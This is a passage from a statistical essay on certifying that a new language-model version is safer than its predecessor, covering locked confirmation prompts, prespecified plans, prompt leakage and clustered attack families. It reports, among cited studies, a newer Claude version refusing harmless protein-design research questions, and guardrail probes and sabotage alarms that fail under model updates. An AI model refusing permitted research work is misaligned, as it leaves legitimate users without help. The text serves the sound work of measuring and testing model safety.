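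Their simplest remedy is to explore with half of the query budget and test with the other half. The search method runs as before and produces a list of patterns, and new queries are then used to compute a p-value for each one. The procedure converts each p-value p into an e-value, E = κp^(κ−1), with κ fixed in advance between 0 and 1. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the pattern is not real, so in that case the chance of a value of 20 or more is at most 5%. If the list may contain up to K patterns and the target false discovery rate is α, the procedure keeps the k patterns with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which all k of those e-values are at least K/(kα).

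With K = 10, α = 10% and κ = ½, a pattern that passes alone needs an e-value of 100, which requires a p-value of 0.000025. If five patterns pass together, each needs an e-value of only 20, or a p-value of about 0.0006. The rule is strict because it has to work however the patterns are related to one another. The experiments used a variant that is easier to pass.

This wrapper reduced the average false discovery rate to around the 10% target, although some methods still exceeded it on some tasks, perhaps because the agents had worded some patterns too loosely to test. It also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average for the same number of queries. A more elaborate method, DISCO, alternates between searching and testing and recovers some of the lost discoveries. In its basic form, the agent choosing what to test next sees only whether the evidence for each earlier pattern is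 weak or strong, not the target model's outputs. Even so, at a false discovery rate of 10%, about one reported pattern in ten may be false, which is acceptable for a list of leads but not for a certificate on which a release depends.

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) applied explore-then-test less formally to two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They used 1,000 prompts to generate descriptions of how the versions differ and 500 others to check them. One description was that the newer preview version organises information in tables more often, and a judge found this difference in 11.4% of the held-out pairs. A separate count found tables in 0.7% of the stable version's responses and 13.9% of the preview's. An informal check is enough for a shift that large, but a safety difference of one point would be about the same size as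 its standard error, assuming 500 prompts and 5% discordant pairs.

### One claim and one test

The design for a certificate narrows the search to a single claim before the test begins. In the running example, suppose the developer has 4,000 prompts from 40 attack families. A random draw assigns 20 families to discovery and 20 to confirmation, keeping each family whole so that near-copies of a prompt do not land on both sides. The developer then takes these steps:

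1. Explore the discovery data without restriction, comparing checkpoints, reading transcripts and trying different judges and margins.
2. Write down one claim, such as "checkpoint 14 is safer than the current version by more than 1 point", with the full plan for testing it.
3. Run both versions on the 2,000 locked prompts.
4. Compute the lower bound once, by the method in the plan.
5. Report the result whether or not the bound clears the margin.

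The gain might be 3 points in the discovery data and 2.0 in the confirmation data. A drop like this is expected from selection and does not count against the new version. The developer should also not pool the two halves afterwards to get a smaller standard error, because that would bring the exaggerated gain from the discovery data back into the estimate.

The proof that this works is short. Let D be the true gain in the claim that the developer chose, and L the lower bound computed from the confirmation data. Take the discovery data as given. The claim is then fixed, because it depends only on those data. The confirmation data are independent of them, so they behave exactly as they would if someone had named that claim years earlier. For a fixed claim, the ordinary bound satisfies

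P(L > D | discovery data) ≤ 5%.

A certificate is false if the true gain D does not exceed the margin m but the bound L does, so D ≤ m < L. This can happen only if L > D, which has probability at most 5%, so the probability of a false certificate is also at most 5%. This limit holds for every possible set of discovery data, and therefore on average over all of them, however many checkpoints, categories or prompts the developer searched. Zhang and colleagues use the same reasoning for their release procedure.

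The proof assumes that the ordinary bound is valid for a claim fixed in advance and that the two parts of the data are independent. Splitting the data does not repair a bound that ignores correlation within attack families, and duplicated prompts can undermine independence. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied classifiers that read a language model's internal activations to flag harmful prompts. For the later part of the study, they grouped prompts with heavily overlapping wording and kept each group on one side of a split. A check that ignored capitals and spacing still found one matching pair across those splits. It also found seven pairs in an earlier dataset that they had split without such grouping. Eight pairs will not change much among thousands of prompts, but a test suite generated from templates can contain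 far more.

Under the procedure of Zhang and colleagues, the old version stays in service after a failed test, and a repaired candidate needs either new confirmation data or a plan for repeated testing that the developer fixed before first looking at the data. Stopping a test early because the bound looks good so far also requires such a plan. If ten candidates that just miss the margin are each given a 5% test on fresh data, the chance that at least one receives a certificate is about 40%. Readers outside the company therefore need reports of failed tests to distinguish one success in one attempt from one success in ten.

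### What the lock contains

Choosing among candidates is only one way to search. Any decision left open until the confirmation outcomes are visible gives the developer another.

| Item | What the plan fixes | How an open choice could raise the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Versions and settings | Model weights, system prompt, sampling temperature, safety filters, number of answers per prompt | Rerunning with other settings until the result is good |
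| Prompts | Exact texts and the rule that selected them | Replacing prompts on which the new version failed |
| Judge | Model or staff, instructions, threshold, handling of disputes | Relabelling borderline responses |
| Margin | Size, direction, absolute or relative | Lowering the margin to just below the bound |
| Cluster definition | Which outcomes count as one group | Choosing the grouping with the smallest standard error |
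| Estimator | Formula for the gain and the bound, weight of each family, error rate | Trying several methods and reporting the highest bound |
| Exclusions | Treatment of timeouts, blocked requests and unreadable verdicts | Dropping losses as "invalid" |

Exclusions are easy to overlook because each one can look reasonable by itself. In the running example, if someone reads the 30 losses and discards 10 because the prompts were ambiguous, the estimate rises from 2.0 to 2.5 points and L from 1.18 to about 1.7. An honest reviewer might well find 10 ambiguous prompts among the losses, but would probably also have found some among the 70 gains if they had reviewed those too. The plan should therefore state an exclusion rule that does not depend on which version failed, and whoever applies it should not know the verdicts.

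*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) applies a rule of this kind in a simulation that does not involve language models. The simulation measured the false-alarm rate of a method for detecting faults in a decision-making system. The plan excluded any unit of the system that the simulated traffic reached too rarely, using a cut-off fixed beforehand. This removed 17 of the 72 units before the test and one more during it, and the paper reports these exclusions as results. It also reports separately whether the plan was followed and whether the safety claim succeeded, so that a disappointing outcome cannot be used as a reason to declare the run invalid.

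Their result also shows how much the cluster definition matters. The method produced no false faults. Under the plan, the 20 physical components were the independent units, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on the false-fault rate was 13.9%, below the prespecified limit of 20%. The same components appeared under several traffic conditions, making 54 units in all. Counting those as independent would lower the bound to 5.4%, a figure Zhu and Chang report only as a description. If the limit had been 10%, the method would have met it only with all 54 units counted as independent.

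A fixed setting can have different effects when another part of the system changes. Shire and Kim set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the underlying language model while keeping the classifier and threshold fixed. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the share of benign prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. A developer who deploys a model with such a classifier as a filter should therefore lock the two together and test them as one system.

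### Prompts chosen because the old version failed

Keeping prompts secret stops developers from preparing for the test and models from being trained on the prompts. The proof also requires that nobody used outcomes on the locked prompts to choose the claim or the prompts. Even prompts that have been secret for a year break this condition if someone chose them because the old version had failed on them.

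Suppose two versions are identical and each responds unsafely to every prompt half the time, at random. A red team (a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses) runs the old version on 4,000 prompts and keeps the 2,000 or so that drew an unsafe response. If the developer reuses those recorded responses as the old version's results, its unsafe rate is 100% because only failures were kept. The new version fails on about 50% of the same prompts. The estimated gain is about 50 points and L is about 48, although the true gain is zero.

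Even a few prompts that enter the set this way can cause serious bias. If 40 of the 2,000 locked prompts come from such a collection, the recorded results add about 20 spurious gains, or 1 percentage point, which equals the margin in the example.

Running the old version again on the same prompts removes the bias in this case, because its unsafe rate falls back to 50%. Rerunning does not help when failures are stable. Suppose each version always fails on its own fixed half of all prompts, and the two halves are unrelated, so the versions are equally safe overall. On the prompts the old version failed, it fails every one again in each rerun, while the new version fails half of them. The new version's 50-point gain is real on those prompts but does not hold for prompts in general. If the prompts had been selected because the new version failed them, it would show a 50-point loss.

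A set built from past failures is still useful for checking whether an update fixed them. To support the claim that the new version is safer, the developer needs prompts chosen without regard to how either version responds. Prompts that succeeded against an unrelated third model are a reasonable compromise, since they are difficult but were not selected for succeeding against either version.

The opposite bias arises when the developer reuses the results from the old version's release test. The developer may have chosen that version partly because it got lucky on those prompts, so its recorded unsafe rate is likely to be too low, which makes the new version look worse by comparison. This bias does not lead the developer to wrongly certify a new version as safe, but it can block a better model. Running both versions again on prompts that weren't used to choose either one avoids both biases.

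### Several claims from one locked set

A developer who tests several claims on the same confirmation data generally needs to correct for multiple testing if success on any one of them is enough. The exception is claims that rest on the same lower bound, such as "safer" and "safer by more than 1 point", which need no correction because they are wrong only when that bound is wrong. A requirement that a model pass on every slice also needs no correction, as the 32-slice simulation showed.

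The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the claims. With two claims, each gets 2.5%, the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 1.96, and L in the example falls from 1.18 to 1.02 points, which is barely enough to support the claim of a gain above 1 point. With three claims, L falls to 0.94 and no longer supports it. The shares can be unequal if the developer sets them in advance. Giving 4% to the main claim and dividing the other 1% among the remaining claims leaves L at 1.13.

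The developer can also fix the order of the claims and test each one at the full 5% level, stopping at the first failure. This procedure can issue a false certificate only if the first false claim in the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. However, if the developer puts a doubtful checkpoint ahead of a good one and the doubtful one fails, the good one is never tested. A fixed order therefore suits cases where earlier work clearly ranks the candidates, while Bonferroni suits candidates that look equally promising.

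### Using the locked data again

After a failed test, the developer has reason to reuse the prompts because they were expensive. Whether this is legitimate depends on what the test revealed. If the developer saw which prompts the candidate failed on, the next candidate can improve on just those prompts, and the bound is no longer valid.

If the developer learned only that the candidate failed, much less information has leaked. Suppose an auditor holds the locked prompts and reports only "pass" or "fail", and the developer may submit up to five candidates in turn, stopping at the first pass. Before the third submission, the developer has learned only that two candidates failed. Given the discovery data, the third candidate is therefore the one the developer would submit after two failures, and it is as fixed as if the plan had described it. Testing each of the five at 1% keeps the total error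 at 5%. In the example, L at that level would be 0.84 points, so a gain of 2.0 would no longer be enough. The scheme fails if the auditor reveals anything more, such as that a candidate "did badly on role-play".

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues developed a more general approach to reuse. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) connects the problem to differential privacy, a set of methods for limiting how much any single record can influence a published answer. If no single prompt has much influence on the answers, a developer who keeps asking questions cannot tailor a model closely to those prompts. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) turns this into an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each question, the algorithm compares the average on a training set with the average on the locked set, or holdout. If the two roughly agree, it returns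 the training figure, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and deducts one from a budget, B, which limits how many times this can happen before the holdout must be retired.

The noise that Thresholdout adds makes it hard to use for differences of a point or two. With n prompts, a budget of B and noise of scale σ, the basic privacy guarantee is that changing one prompt alters the probability of any sequence of answers by a factor of at most e^(2B/(σn)). With 2,000 prompts, a budget of 10 and a noise scale of 1 point (σ = 0.01), the exponent is 1 and the factor is about 2.7. This is weak protection, yet the noise is already as large as the margin. Paired scores need twice as much noise for the same guarantee, because they run from −1 to +1 instead of 0 to 1. Thresholdout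 makes sense when there are hundreds of thousands of examples and the developer mainly wants a warning of overfitting.

*The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out another limit of the reusable holdout: the number of bad hypotheses it can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size. The paper's alternative releases only yes-or-no answers, while the reusable holdout also releases estimated p-values. The alternative is meant for confirming hypotheses that scientists have already formed on separate exploration data. It is close to the auditor who answers only "pass" or "fail", and it is the more practical form of reuse for a developer with a few thousand prompts.

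Using fresh confirmation data for every release avoids these complications, but the risk of a false certificate can still accumulate over many releases. A company that tests each release at a 5% error rate should expect at most one false certificate in 20 releases. To keep the chance of any false certificate over the whole series to at most 5%, it needs an error budget. Zhang and colleagues describe the simplest kind, which assigns each attempt its own error rate in advance so that the total stays within the limit. Five planned releases could get 1% each. If the series has no fixed end, the company can start at 2.5% and halve the rate each time, though the later tests soon become hard to pass.

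A separate error rate for each release seems adequate to me for ordinary updates that a developer can withdraw, provided the developer publishes how many attempts it made. A total error budget across releases is justified when one false certificate could do lasting damage.

### How locked prompts leak

Testing a model through a provider's servers gives the provider the prompts, which it may store. Its staff may read them while investigating abuse, and depending on the contract, the provider may train on them. If the old version ran on the locked prompts a year ago, the new version may have trained on them since. It could then refuse those 2,000 prompts without being any safer against the techniques behind them. The proof also fails in this case, because the new version is no longer independent of the confirmation data. Using a judge hosted by an outside company also exposes the prompts, because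 that company receives each one together with the response.

Filtering training data can leave some evaluation items in it. Before training small add-ons to a model on public conversations about harmlessness, Shire and Kim removed 7,598 examples whose prompt matched an item in their evaluation data. They later found that the filter had checked only each conversation's opening prompt. By the end of training, 763 distinct evaluation items had appeared in later turns. Their conclusion held when they repeated the analysis without those items, but they could not rule out paraphrases, which an exact match would miss.

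It is safest to finish training the new version before showing the locked prompts to either version. If the provider agrees, the auditor can run the models on hardware the auditor controls, so that the provider never receives the prompts. Otherwise the auditor can ask for a contract that forbids storing the prompts, or write new ones for each test. Prompts also don't stay secret indefinitely. Shire and Kim tested an alarm that uses a small set of reserved harmful prompts to detect sabotaged updates, and they note that it works only while the attacker does not know those prompts.

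### Proving that the lock held

Outsiders can't verify a lock unless it leaves records. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing a single character in the file produces a different code, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct a long, unpredictable file from its code. The developer can publish the hashes of the prompts, the analysis plan and the model weights before the test, then release the files later or show them only to an auditor. A short plan with few possible wordings is easier to guess, so the developer should add a random string to it before hashing.

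A hash shows that a file has not changed since someone recorded the hash, but not when they recorded it. To prove the date, the developer can send the hash to a timestamping service, which signs it together with the date, or deposit the plan in a public registry. Neither record can show that nobody looked at the outcomes beforehand. Access logs on the machine that holds the prompts give some evidence that nobody did, as does having the auditor run the test.

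Shire and Kim identified datasets and inputs by their SHA-256 hashes and registered predictions as dated entries in their own code repository. Of the 88 registered predictions behind claims in the paper, 83 are dated before the recorded time of the run, two are not, and three have no result file listed in the registry to compare. This is weaker than a public registry because the entry dates come from the contributor's computer, and the repository is private, so outsiders have to request the server's log of when entries arrived. But the paper lists all 137 entries, including 24 predictions that failed and three that the data refuted, which makes selective reporting much harder.

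It also discloses an early look at the alarm scores. After Shire and Kim registered the alarm for sabotaged updates, but before its official run, a check on a workstation read the scores for all 30 attacked models and printed how many exceeded a provisional cut-off. They had planned to count detections among the nine models in which the attack had clearly worked, but after the check they switched to a subset of eight that also met a second criterion. The registered text mentioned both sets, the alarm caught every model in each, and no threshold changed, so the early look did not affect the conclusion. Readers can judge this only because the paper reports both counts.

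In another part of the study, a trial run with partly substituted data printed detection counts for a different defence before that defence's official run. Both incidents happened while people were checking that their software worked, which is probably how most locks fail. A developer can test the software on discovery data or invented outcomes and keep the confirmation files on a machine that the test scripts cannot reach.

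### Does splitting waste data?

The drawback of this design is that half the prompts do not count towards the final bound. With the same rates of gains and losses, all 4,000 prompts in the example would give a standard error of 0.35 points and an L of 1.42, compared with an L of 1.18 from the locked half. A developer who has only one claim, fixed before any testing, should use all the data for the test.

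For a short list of claims fixed in advance, the choice between splitting the data and testing every claim on all of it depends on the number of claims. Halving the data multiplies the standard error by √2, so the allowance for error becomes 1.645 × √2 = 2.33 standard errors of the full data, the same multiplier that Bonferroni requires for five claims. With fewer than five claims, testing all of them on the full data gives a higher bound for the same estimate. With more than five, splitting does better. For 100 claims, the corrected bound on all 4,000 prompts would be 0.84 points. Bonferroni is somewhat too strict when the claims are closely related, which moves the break-even point above five.

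However, most exploration does not produce a countable list of the categories considered. A researcher who reads transcripts, notices that the new version handles role-play better and then defines a category for it has implicitly considered every other category they might have noticed. No correction on the full data can account for these, but splitting the data into discovery and confirmation sets does not require knowing what they were.

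Unrestricted search can also offset part of its disadvantage by finding better models. Zhang and colleagues built an artificial family of models in which combining parts of the old and new versions separately works better than blending the two as a whole. They searched 441 candidates of each type on development data and put the chosen one through a separate test. With 2,048 examples per slice, the search that combined parts separately yielded nearly four times the average improvement of the search over whole blends. None of the nine search configurations released a harmful model in any of its 4,000 trials. They designed the example to favour flexible search, so it shows only that such a gain can survive the test. Their failed digit experiment, in which they divided a small dataset into four parts, is a reason not to count on the same gain when data are scarce.

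The discovery and confirmation sets do not have to be the same size. With 1,000 prompts for discovery and 3,000 for confirmation, L in the example would be 1.33 points. The smaller discovery set makes the developer more likely to pick a mediocre checkpoint, which lowers the chance of a certificate but does not make a false one more likely. After the test, the developer can add the locked prompts to the discovery data for the next version, so each release needs only a new locked set.

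## Correlated outcomes within prompts and attack families

The lower bound of 1.18 points in the running example is valid only if the 2,000 locked prompts are independent, which is unlikely because they come from 20 attack families of 100 prompts each. Locking the data does not fix this, because outcomes within a family would be correlated even if nobody had explored any data beforehand. If the tested families represent a wider range of attacks, even weak correlation within them can raise the rate of false certification from 5% to 12% or 25%.

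### Where the correlation comes from

Outcomes are correlated when they share something that affects whether the response is unsafe, and repeated answers to one prompt share almost everything. A developer who samples five answers to each of 400 prompts has 2,000 outcomes, but a prompt that the model always refuses adds five safe outcomes. Miller warns against pooling all the answers into one standard error for this reason. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 held-out prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. Readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is what users experience, because the card does not give the number of bad responses. It says only that one of the four prompts disrupted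 the model in about half of the sampled answers.

Paraphrases and translations of a prompt share the same underlying question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses 30 questions about whether a model accepts being stopped or modified, each written in six paraphrases. That makes 180 prompts, but the analysis treats only the 30 questions as independent. The MGSM benchmark has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages.

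Test builders also put one harmful request through several attacks, or apply one attack template to many requests, as in the running example. When the outcomes share a request, most of the attacks will fail if safety training covered that request thoroughly. Sharing a template matters most when comparing versions, because an update can teach a model to recognise the template, and its responses to the whole family then become safe together. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) note in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that developers may train a system to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside is harmless. They list this as one possible reason why three of the eight systems they tested gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain requests.

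An adaptive attacker reads each response before writing the next attempt. If the attacker finds an effective wording early, one run may produce dozens of unsafe responses while another produces none, so each run is a cluster. If the attacker carries successful wordings from one request to the next, the whole campaign is one cluster. Adaptation also prevents pairing results by prompt, because the attacker sends different prompts to the two versions. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026), a benchmark of dangerous biomedical requests, avoids both problems by sending every prompt in a fresh conversation and never basing a prompt on earlier output. This simplifies the statistics but leaves out adaptive attacks, which real users can mount.

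### Nested and crossed groups

These groups can nest. Every answer belongs to one prompt, and in the running example every prompt belongs to one family. Treating the family as the cluster therefore also allows for correlation between answers to the same prompt.

A prompt can also belong to two groups at once, one for its request and one for its attack. Maple and colleagues used 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, and applied 12 attacks to each request, of which they analysed 11. Each of the 2,904 attacked prompts in the analysis therefore shares its request with 10 others and its attack with 263 others. Grouping by request alone or by attack alone doesn't give independent clusters, because some prompts in different groups still share the other factor.

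The choice of group can greatly change a conclusion. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of models the same 141 questions about biological research. In their main comparison of 18 models, the estimated odds of refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's four models as for the others. Grouping the outcomes by prompt gave a 95% interval of 14.6 to 30.3, while grouping them by model gave 5.7 to 77.6. The second interval better reflects the uncertainty, as they acknowledge, because a comparison between developers' models can't be more precise than 18 models allow, however many prompts each one answers.

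### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between two outcomes from the same cluster. Equivalently, it is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

ρ = variance between clusters / (variance between clusters + variance within clusters).

In a comparison of two versions, the outcome is the paired score of +1, −1 or 0.

Suppose each cluster has k scores, each with variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum includes k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

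kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ² = kσ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

If the clusters are independent of one another, their variances add. Dividing by the square of the total number of scores, n, gives the variance of the average:

(σ² / n) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance for independent prompts. The second, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, is the design effect. It equals 1 when ρ is zero, and k when all the scores in a cluster are identical, in which case each cluster counts as a single observation. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* cautions against using the effective sample size as a real count in an exact binomial calculation, because the design effect corrects only the variance.

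Even a correlation of 0.01 roughly halves the effective sample size when each family has 100 prompts, because the formula multiplies the correlation by 99. The design effect is 1.99, so 2,000 prompts provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. With ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 5.95 and the effective sample size is about 340.

In the example, each score has a variance of 0.0496, so a ρ of 0.05 means that the families' true gains have a standard deviation of 5 points. This would happen if the update cut the unsafe rate by about 23 points in one family and did nothing for the other 19. The average gain would then be a little over 1 point, but it would be zero if the test left out that one family.

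When attacks and requests cross, each contributes its own term. With A attacks and R requests, the variance of the average is

σ² × [ρ_A / A + ρ_R / R + (1 − ρ_A − ρ_R) / (AR)],

where ρ_A and ρ_R are the shares of variance due to attacks and to requests. Take the 11 attacks and 264 requests of the MLCommons benchmark and suppose, for illustration, that each share is 5%. The design effect is then about 14.6, and the attacks account for 90% of the variance simply because there are so few of them.

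### What pairing removes

The ρ in these formulas is the correlation of the paired scores, which can differ greatly from the correlation of either version's own results. Suppose the old version responds unsafely to 30% of prompts in one family and 3% in another. If the new version lowers these rates to 28% and 1%, the gain is 2 points in both families. Each version's outcomes are strongly clustered, but the gain does not vary between families because their difficulty cancels in the difference.

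Now suppose the new version's rates are 20% and 9%. The average gain is still 2 points, but it combines a 10-point gain in one family with a 6-point loss in the other. Pairing cannot remove this variation because the two versions do not share it. More generally, the old version's unsafe rate in a family is that family's difficulty, a, and the new version's is a − D − b, where b is the extra gain or loss specific to that family. Subtracting the new rate from the old leaves D + b. For paired scores, ρ depends on how much b varies.

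Differences in difficulty between requests can account for most of the correlation in the raw outcomes. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared seven safeguards by attacking each separately and recording which harmful requests got through. One safeguard blocked almost everything and was left out. The 15 pairs among the other six had correlations between 0.488 and 0.646, while two independent runs of the same attack on a model with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.620. The safeguards agreed no more than one would expect from some requests being easier to get through than others, so the correlations need not indicate a shared weakness.

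In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, four models answered the same 120 prompts five times each. The design effect for the overall rate is 5.90, but the paper does not apply it to comparisons between models, because the shared prompts make those comparisons more precise. This reasoning holds for prompt difficulty that the models share. However, if one model reacts to a particular prompt differently from another, it will probably do so in most of the five answers, so those five paired scores are still correlated.

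### How often the naive bound is wrong

Suppose the true gain is exactly 1 point, the margin in the example, so a certificate of "safer by more than 1 point" would be false. The analyst issues it whenever the estimate exceeds 1 point by more than 1.645 naive standard errors. But the real standard error is the naive one multiplied by the square root of the design effect. With a design effect of 1.99, the estimate needs to exceed 1 point by only 1.645 / 1.41 = 1.17 real standard errors, which a normally distributed estimate does 12% of the time. With a design effect of 5.95, the threshold falls to 0.67 real standard errors, and the probability rises to 25%.

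| ρ | Spread of true gains across families (standard deviation) | Design effect | Effective sample size | Real standard error | False certification at the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1 | 2,000 | 0.50 points | 5% |
| 0.01 | 2.2 points | 1.99 | 1,005 | 0.70 points | 12% |
| 0.05 | 5.0 points | 5.95 | 336 | 1.21 points | 25% |
| 0.20 | 10.0 points | 20.8 | 96 | 2.27 points | 36% |

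These figures assume that the 20 families are a sample from a larger population of attacks, so a claim about exactly those 20 families needs a different calculation. The figures also rely on the normal approximation, which is rough with so few families.

A new version that is only as safe as the old one also receives the certificate in about 0.01% of repetitions when prompts are independent, but in about 7% when ρ is 0.05.

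The result in the example looks much weaker after this correction. If the analyst knew that ρ was 0.01, L would fall from 1.18 to 0.84 points. The analyst could still conclude that the new version is safer, but no longer that it is safer by more than 1 point. If ρ were 0.05, L would be almost exactly zero. In practice the analyst does not know ρ and has to calculate the bound from the variation between whole clusters.

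An exact method does not solve the problem, because it also assumes independent prompts. In the example, the Clopper–Pearson and Bonferroni bound subtracts about 1.4 points from the estimate, compared with 0.8 for the normal approximation. This larger margin keeps the false-certification rate to about 2% when ρ is 0.01, but the rate is about 12% when ρ is 0.05.

Writing more prompts for the same families makes the naive bound less reliable. With 20 families and a ρ of 0.05, the false-certification rate is about 9% with 10 prompts per family, 25% with 100 and 41% with 1,000. The naive standard error keeps shrinking, but the true standard error never falls below 1.1 points, because the extra prompts provide no information about attacks outside the 20 families. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern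 for other shared sources of error, such as the choice of judge model and the wording of its instructions. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, naive 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the sample grew. In applications to safety and political ideology, the naive standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

### Measured correlations

In 2024, Miller compared clustered and naive standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered error was 3.05 times as large as the naive error on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM. On RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, the ratio was 1.10. Squaring these ratios gives the design effects.

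Later studies report ρ directly. For repeated attempts at the same task, *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) found values of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests retrieval and reasoning. The correlation is even higher in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance advice that generates about 45 questions from each rule. There ρ averages 0.90, so the whole test gives about as much information as 130 independent questions. Accounting for this widens the 95% interval for a model with 75% accuracy from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points. Three leading models scored within a point of one another, and none of the differences between the closest pairs of top models was significant when the analysis treated each rule as one unit.

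| Test | Cluster | ρ | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (Miller) | About 16 questions on one passage | about 0.5* | 9.3 |
| MGSM (Miller) | 10 translations of one problem | about 0.3* | 3.5 |
| RACE-H (Miller) | About 3 questions on one passage | about 0.1* | 1.2 |
| *Who Gets Named* | 20 answers to one prompt | 0.26 | 5.9 |
| *DiagnosticIQ* | About 45 questions from one rule | 0.90 | 40 |
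| BioDisclose (Zhu and colleagues) | 20 prompts on one scenario | 0.03–0.36* | 1.6–7.9* |

\* Calculated from the published standard errors or intervals.

All of these values describe individual models' results, not paired differences between models. They show that large design effects are common when a test reuses its material, but a developer can't use them to calculate the bound on a safety gain.

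### Changes between versions of Claude Opus

Weidener and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 the same 141 questions five times each. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave nearly identical results, with three discordant trials in each direction. Between 4.5 and 4.7, 112 of 703 matched trials changed from an answer to a refusal and one changed the other way.

Those 112 changes come from only 23 prompts, which had 115 trials in total, five per prompt. When the outcome changed for a prompt, it changed in almost every trial, so ρ within a prompt is close to 1. If the trials were independent, the 15.8-point rise in refusals would have a standard error of 1.4 points and a lower bound of about 13.5. Counting each prompt once gives a standard error of about 3.1 points and a lower bound of about 11. The rise is clear either way, but running each prompt five times instead of once added almost nothing to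 the precision. For a difference of one or two points, treating the trials as independent could change the conclusion.

This rise in refusals was not a safety gain, because 21 of the 23 prompts were harmless research questions and all three versions already refused every prompt in the most dangerous category.

The changes also clustered by type of task. Among the harmless prompts, Opus 4.7 began refusing eight of the nine about designing proteins that bind to a target and five of the six about designing new proteins from scratch, but only two of the eight about enzymes. Anthropic's models already tended to refuse most of the enzyme prompts. A rough calculation from these counts gives a ρ of about 0.35 for the 47 harmless prompts grouped by task, and pairing does not remove this correlation because the change itself varies by task.

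The same study reports a ρ of only about 0.022 for prompts across the whole panel, because the differences between models are far larger than the differences between prompts. A developer who used this value to compare Opus versions would estimate a design effect of 1.1 for five trials per prompt, when the true figure is close to 5.

### Scenarios and attack families in BioDisclose

The 480 prompts in BioDisclose come from 24 dangerous scenarios, each written in four framings (role-play, academic, historical and step-by-step) with five variants of each. Zhu and colleagues counted how often five models disclosed detailed technical information, and based their intervals on the scenarios. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed such information on 44 prompts, of which 24 came from the four scenarios about human gene editing. None came from the 12 scenarios about pathogens, synthetic biology and animal research.

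Pairing does not remove this clustering. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed details at a rate 27.5 percentage points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro (95% interval 15.0 to 39.6), which corresponds to a standard error of about 6.3 points. If the prompts were independent, the standard error would be at most 2.8 points, even in the worst case, where the two models never failed on the same prompt. The design effect for this paired difference is therefore at least 4.9, and ρ within a scenario is at least 0.2.

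Ignoring the scenarios would have changed the result of one of the ten comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro disclosed details 12.5 percentage points less often than DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the scenario-level p-value was 0.056 after correcting for the number of comparisons. Treating the prompts as independent would have made the difference significant regardless of how the two models' failures overlapped.

There appears to be no published estimate of ρ for safety outcomes grouped by attack family, for single models or for paired differences. The closest substitute is the data from the four framings in BioDisclose. Overall, Qwen 3.7 Max disclosed details 14.8 points more often than DeepSeek V4 Pro. The gap was 31.7 points in role-play, but with step-by-step requests DeepSeek disclosed details 4.2 points more often than Qwen. A rough calculation from the counts for all ten pairs of models gives values of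 ρ between zero and about 0.1 for paired differences within a framing. This range includes the 0.01 and 0.05 used in the example, so both values seem plausible.

Four framings are too few to estimate ρ well, though, and the gap between models from different developers probably varies more across attacks than the gap between successive versions of one model. Zhu and colleagues also resample only the scenarios, so their intervals do not account for new framings. The developer's own discovery data are a better guide to ρ because they contain 20 families of the same kind as the locked ones and come from the versions being compared.

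## Lower bounds computed from whole clusters

The analyst can compute a valid lower bound without knowing ρ by estimating the error from how much the 20 families' average gains differ. Each average already reflects any correlation among the prompts in its family. This works only if the families are independent of one another, and it leaves 20 observations instead of the apparent 2,000.

### The t bound

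Let d_gi be the score of prompt i in family g, D̂ the average over all n prompts, and G the number of families. The cluster-robust standard error is the square root of

SE² = G / (G − 1) × (1 / n²) × Σ_g [Σ_i (d_gi − D̂)]².

The inner sum adds up the deviations within a family before squaring them. Independent deviations largely cancel in that sum, while deviations in the same direction accumulate, so the formula works for any pattern of correlation inside a family. The lower bound is

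L = D̂ − t × SE,

where t is the 95% quantile of Student's t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. With 20 families, t is 1.729 instead of the normal 1.645. The difference allows for the error in a standard error that rests on only 20 averages.

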